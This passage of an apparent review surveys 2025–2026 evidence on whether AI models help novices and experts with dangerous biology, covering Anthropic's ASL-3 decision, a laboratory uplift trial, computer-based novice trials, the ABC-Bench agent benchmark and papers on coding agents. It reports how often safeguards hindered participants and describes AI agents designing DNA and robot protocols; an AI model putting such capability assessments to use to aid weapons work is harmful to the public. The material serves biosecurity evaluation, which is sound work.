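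Anthropic drew this criticism partly because it had published more than its competitors. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven AI companies, of which only Anthropic had reported a trial of this kind.

Stein-Perlman (2025) was harsher in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He called the trial's threshold "absurd" and objected that Anthropic had not explained how it ruled out dangerous capabilities in Sonnet 4. Showing that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4 does not show that it was safe. He also called the threshold for Deloitte's 33 knowledge questions "absurd", because it required a model to match or beat experts on more than 80% of them. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 each beat the experts on 17 questions, just over half, which Anthropic considered well below the level of concern. His objection about Sonnet 4 is strong because,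 on some readings of the data, its result was close to the 2.8× mark.

#### Tacit knowledge and other physical obstacles

People who doubt that language models add much risk often raise the tacit-knowledge objection, which is that biology takes practical skills that a written answer can't teach. The company tests that Ho and Berg reviewed did not put anyone in a laboratory, and Ho and Berg agreed that the tests did not fully address the objection.

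They also thought the objection was somewhat overstated. Experts discussing virology treat physical skill as one important obstacle among several. And some tacit knowledge is not physical, such as knowing what usually goes wrong with a procedure and what to check first. The VCT tests this kind of knowledge, so anyone who thinks tacit knowledge in the broad sense is the main barrier should give a high score some weight.

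This reply rebuts the claim that models can't convey any tacit knowledge. It is a much weaker response to the narrower claim about manual skill, because a user can still fail when repeating an experiment after a model has correctly diagnosed what went wrong.

Doubters also point out that virology needs well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. The planning trial might have covered how to get access to one, but a plan does not guarantee access. Ho and Berg noted the counterargument that many people already work in such laboratories.

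They thought settling these questions would require laboratory trials, perhaps every six months, and did not expect even those to be conclusive. A trial that supplies a working laboratory could exaggerate the danger, because it removes an obstacle attackers would face. A short trial could also understate the danger, because real attackers might have more time and stronger motivation than paid volunteers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a small pilot trial from later in 2025 with people who had never worked in a biology lab.

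#### Why Epoch still supported ASL-3

Ho and Berg concluded that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They nevertheless thought that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the tests revealed little and what they did reveal made the risk plausible.

These conclusions are compatible because ASL-3 required only that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out danger, and weak tests make danger harder to rule out. By the same logic, companies with poor tests should be more cautious, and so should companies that had published no biological risk tests. In Ho and Berg's review, these were xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

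Within months, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had joined Anthropic in saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*.

### Chat with some agent features, and agents tested alone

Participants in the planning trial used Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. They could turn on extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it answers, and a tool called Research. Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) says that Research "operates agentically", running searches in sequence and using each result to choose the next.

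The trial therefore tested a chat assistant with some agent features. Anthropic does not report how much participants used Research, so readers cannot tell how much of the 38-point gain came from conversation rather than automated searching.

Anthropic tested agents separately, without human participants. In two long-form virology tasks, the model had to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols, using search and biology software. A score below 0.5 would rule out the need for ASL-3, and a score above 0.8 would count as evidence that the model needed it. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task and 0.72 on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635, in the range where Anthropic's rules required further evaluation.

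Opus 4 had passed the upper mark on one of the two tasks, which is a stronger warning than anything in the planning trial. But the 0.83 was a "max of 5" score, apparently the best of five attempts, and a novice might not recognize the best one. Anthropic made the same point about a set of difficult biology questions, on which Opus 4 averaged 0.45 but reached 0.81 when graders counted its best answer out of 30. Anthropic preferred the average for those questions because an attacker could not check which answers were right. On the virology task with the 0.83 score, most of the improvement over earlier models came from the computer-based design work rather than the laboratory protocols.

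The agents did much worse on six short computational biology tasks, which Anthropic used to look for signs that a model could help experts or state programmes develop new threats. On four of the tasks, all the models scored clearly below the threshold for ruling out that ability. On one of the other two, half of the two new models' outputs scored above it. Some of the high scores were misleading because the models had found the answers in published papers or remembered them from training instead of doing the analysis.

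Ho and Berg do not treat the difference between chat assistants and agents as a separate issue. They sort tests into benchmarks, expert questioning and uplift trials, and the other kinds of AI they mention are specialized tools for biological design. Their point about physical skill also applies to agents, since someone still has to do the laboratory work an agent designs. But an agent could take over much of the searching and computer work that novices in the planning trial had to direct themselves. Anthropic reported no trial in which novices worked with an agent like the one that scored 0.83.

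## Later trials with people, and tests of agents working alone, mid-2025 to 2026

Ho and Berg called for laboratory trials in June 2025, and the first large one began that month. Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices access to a fully equipped laboratory, and half of them could also use AI models. Hardly anyone in either group completed the core tasks. In another trial, with models of the same generation, novices did far better with AI than without it, but they worked entirely on computers.

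### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Participants in the laboratory trial had three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a low-risk virus. They also did a pipetting exercise and measured RNA. Hong and colleagues told them what to achieve but not how, so they had to find protocols and choose equipment and materials themselves. The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

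Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, published the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The bottom row was the trial's primary outcome. Only nine people succeeded, five without AI and four with it, so one or two more successes in the AI group could have reversed the order. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI making success much rarer or more than twice as common.

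Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. Subject experts and experienced forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. Because only 6.6% of the control group did, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the primary outcome. It suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely for the average novice.

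Other results were consistent with this. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Those 21 results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones. But they suggest that the models helped people get started, even when they didn't help them finish.

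Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, such as sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells, which people usually learn from a mentor. But more than half of the control group managed it with only the internet. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that text can only describe.

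The models were least useful for molecular cloning, where they often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with access to AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. Using the models more did not predict success at cell culture. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models diagnose problems. Better-trained users might have gained more.

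The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did each task separately rather than as part of one continuous project. Active Site therefore measured help with laboratory skills, and the results don't show whether anyone could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project alone.

Participants asked chat assistants for advice and did the work themselves. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a good estimate for models with added scaffolds and tools, such as software that automates laboratory work, and that it should not be treated as a worst case for the most advanced models.

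### Novices on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Ten participants, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered questions from six of the sets, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each usually did one long coding task, with or without AI. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half to 13 hours.

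Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, or roughly 3.4 times. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times "more accurate", but odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so the figure isn't a ratio of accuracies. The uplift is large and statistically clear, although people with AI still got more than four out of five answers wrong.

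The gain was larger on some tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, where novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%. AI-assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on at least some of these tests, so the results don't show that novices with AI would beat experts given the same amount of time.

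Novices were also overconfident. Those with AI were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident. In a laboratory, a wrong answer could waste weeks of work.

In their written comments, 89.6% of this trial's participants with AI gave no sign that the models' safeguards had made it difficult to obtain sensitive information. The paper's abstract presents this widely quoted figure as the share who reported little difficulty, but some of them may have met obstacles without mentioning them.

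Both trials used models from around mid-2025, so better models can't explain why AI helped so much more on the computer tasks. The kind of work is a likelier explanation, because a participant can copy a model's correct answer straight into a form, but a beginner still has to carry out a correct laboratory instruction by hand. The trials also differed in participants, scoring and statistical power, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

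### When the model worked without the novice

Zhang and colleagues also gave the tasks to models alone. The best model often beat the AI-assisted novices. On a test of molecular biology methods, for example, it scored 49.2%, against the novices' 25.3%. The novices apparently failed to get the models' best answers, or got them but chose others. Many novices compared several models, and about half expressed uncertainty when the answers differed.

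The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people add more on open-ended questions. However, some participants had found questions from this test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early. Those leaks may partly explain the novices' higher score.

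These results come closest in this group of trials to comparing chat assistants with agents, because they cover people with the internet, people with AI, and AI without people. But a model that answers alone is not necessarily an agent, and on most of the tests the models gave a single answer without searching, running code or checking their work. Their lead over the novices shows that people used chat assistants badly, but not what an agent would add.

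The set included tasks built for agents, but the novices consulted chat models on those too and did the rest of the work themselves. They had one agent-like search tool, Google's Deep Research, and used it in 37.5% of the tasks they did with AI. Zhang and colleagues did not randomly assign who used it, so the trial provides no estimate of its separate effect.

A long-form virology task could have given a better comparison, because the models had web search and other tools for it. Unfortunately, it had several flaws:

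- The novices received the key scientific paper, while the models had to find the relevant literature themselves. This probably also reduced the benefit of AI to the novices, who scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without.
- The instructions for people omitted a section that accounted for three of the ten grading criteria in the last part of the task.
- Two of the four models refused most or all of the questions, and each refusal counted as a zero.

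A fair comparison would need a group of people who direct agents, as in the three-group trial outlined at the start, but Zhang and colleagues did not include one.

### Agents on computer and robot tasks

ABC-Bench, which Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, provides better evidence about what agents can do alone. Its three tasks are to design pieces of DNA that fit together into a longer sequence, to work on a harder design problem with no published solution, and to write code for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid between containers. Agents could write and run code on all three tasks, and the robot task included a simulator for checking the work.

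Liu and colleagues tested eight models ten times on each task and compared the models with biologists who had a PhD or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming. The biologists worked without AI and had up to five hours per task.

| Task | Experts' average | Models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| DNA design | 33% | 70–100% |
| Harder design problem | 22% | 39–78% |
| Robot code | 20% | 51–100% |

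Every model that answered beat the median expert on every task. On the harder design problem, three models refused every time, so they have no score, and a fourth refused more than 90% of the time.

The median expert was easy to beat, at least on DNA design. Liu and colleagues' published averages and percentile ranks imply that seven of the twelve experts scored zero on that task and the other five scored 75% or more. Some of the experts' mistakes were in programming, not biology. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that biologists would normally do this work with dedicated design software instead of writing a script. The comparison shows that agents are better than many biologists at biology tasks set as coding problems, which is a narrower skill than biological research.

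Zhang and colleagues also used tasks from ABC-Bench, so the two studies can be roughly compared. On DNA design, novices scored 17% with the internet and 78% with chat models. Two agents from the same generation of models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored 71% and 96% without human help. On the harder problem, novices scored zero with or without AI, while Sonnet 4 scored 39%. Agents may therefore add the most on tasks that a novice wouldn't know how to begin. This evidence is only suggestive, because the novice groups were very small and the two studies may have used different versions or scoring.

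Liu and colleagues then tested the robot task in a wet lab. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the code for a DNA assembly, and a robot carried it out. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts produced the correct DNA. The result matters because most agent tests end with a file and don't show whether it would work.

In these runs, though, a person did much of what a chat assistant's user does. They gave the model the manufacturer's instructions and photographs of the robot, told it where the materials were, loaded its code and pasted back any error messages. The model chose the steps and corrected its own code, but it did not run the laboratory. Although the attempts had no control group, they show that a model's instructions can work in the physical world when a robot rather than a beginner handles the liquids.

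Liu and colleagues write that AI companies already use these tasks in their safety tests. The documents they cite include OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks over many steps.

In April 2026, SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, using only capability tests, including ABC-Bench. The model outscored all the experts on the virology test and did well on ABC-Bench, though it set no records and sometimes made simple coding mistakes. SecureBio also tested whether the model could operate specialized AI tools for designing proteins, but got too few usable runs to conclude much. In a conversation with one of SecureBio's scientists, GPT-5.5 proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real study that had not yet been published.

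### Company trials with novices and experts

Amazon ran a much larger planning trial than Anthropic's 2025 trial. For the biology part, Gupta and colleagues had 139 novices write plans, some while chatting with a then-unreleased Amazon model. They found no material uplift in biology. Graders rated the model's scientific instruction at expert level or better in 19% of the biology cases, so good explanations evidently did not improve the plans much.

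That result doesn't rule out a smaller effect. An improvement counted as material only if it met the study's criteria both for plans written from scratch and for plans revised with AI. Anthropic's trial used a different model and rubric, so the two trials don't directly contradict each other.

Anthropic has moved on to trials with biologists who have PhDs. In the virology trial in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, experts with the model scored 1.97 times as high as experts with only the internet. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview included two more uplift trials. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on that card, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in the virology trial, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

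The drop from 6.6 to 4.3 errors is between two models, so it measures progress from one model to another, not uplift over the internet. Errors didn't fall with every new model either. People using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than people using Opus 4.6. The models might really differ, but the gap could also be due to chance or differences between the participants.

Anthropic tests experts because it now asks a harder question than it did about Opus 4. In an outside review of Anthropic's risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR explains that a model would cross the company's higher threshold if it let a well-resourced team replace the rare expertise needed to design and use a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded from tests with people and automated tests that Mythos 5.1 could not do this.

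Anthropic (2026) was less certain about an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. It placed the model below the higher threshold but called this judgment much less clear than before, and thought that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On its page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company describes that model, released in November 2026, as highly capable in biology research and limits access to vetted organizations.

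### Whether agents change the risk

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, argues that agents that write code can now operate specialized biological models for novices and help experts test many more designs. These models were previously hard to use without programming skills. In the authors' view, this change undermines the earlier belief among researchers that language models mainly helped novices, by explaining existing knowledge, while specialized models mainly helped experts, by designing new things. They expect that agents will also modify specialized models or build new ones.

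Their evidence is a case study in which one of the three, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to adapt an existing biological model in a weekend. A specialist had earlier needed several weeks for similar work. But the engineer could use code that other researchers had since published, and many novices in biology don't know how to train AI models. Righetti and colleagues acknowledge that a precise estimate would need a control group.

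They also suggest that the risk may be limited because biological models depend on experimental data, which an agent can't produce just by writing better code. They estimate that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million, while the data used to train it cost about $12 billion. If data is the main obstacle, faster coding will add less risk than they fear.

The position paper *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, puts more weight on physical work. It argues that participants in public debate confuse giving information with carrying out science. Agents are increasingly good at planning and at running structured workflows through software or robots, but they still struggle with hands-on laboratory work, unclear physical results and problems with no set procedure. They therefore mainly benefit people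 who already have suitable equipment, such as well-funded groups, and help a lone novice much less.

The laboratory evidence fits this argument fairly well. Hong's novices had good advice available and still mostly failed at the harder tasks, while the robot runs succeeded with the machine, materials and instructions already supplied. But Hong and colleagues tested chat assistants, so their result doesn't show how much an agent would have helped the same people. And three successful runs of one procedure are little evidence of how agents cope when an experiment fails for no obvious reason.

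The two arguments mostly concern different parts of the work. Righetti and colleagues argue persuasively that agents can take over computer work that used to require a specialist, and the ABC-Bench scores support them. The position paper makes a persuasive case that a laboratory is still needed. They differ more on novices, who Righetti and colleagues expect will gain access to tools that only specialists could use before. That access would matter most if novices could also have someone else do the physical work, which is why both papers recommend stronger screening of synthetic DNA orders.
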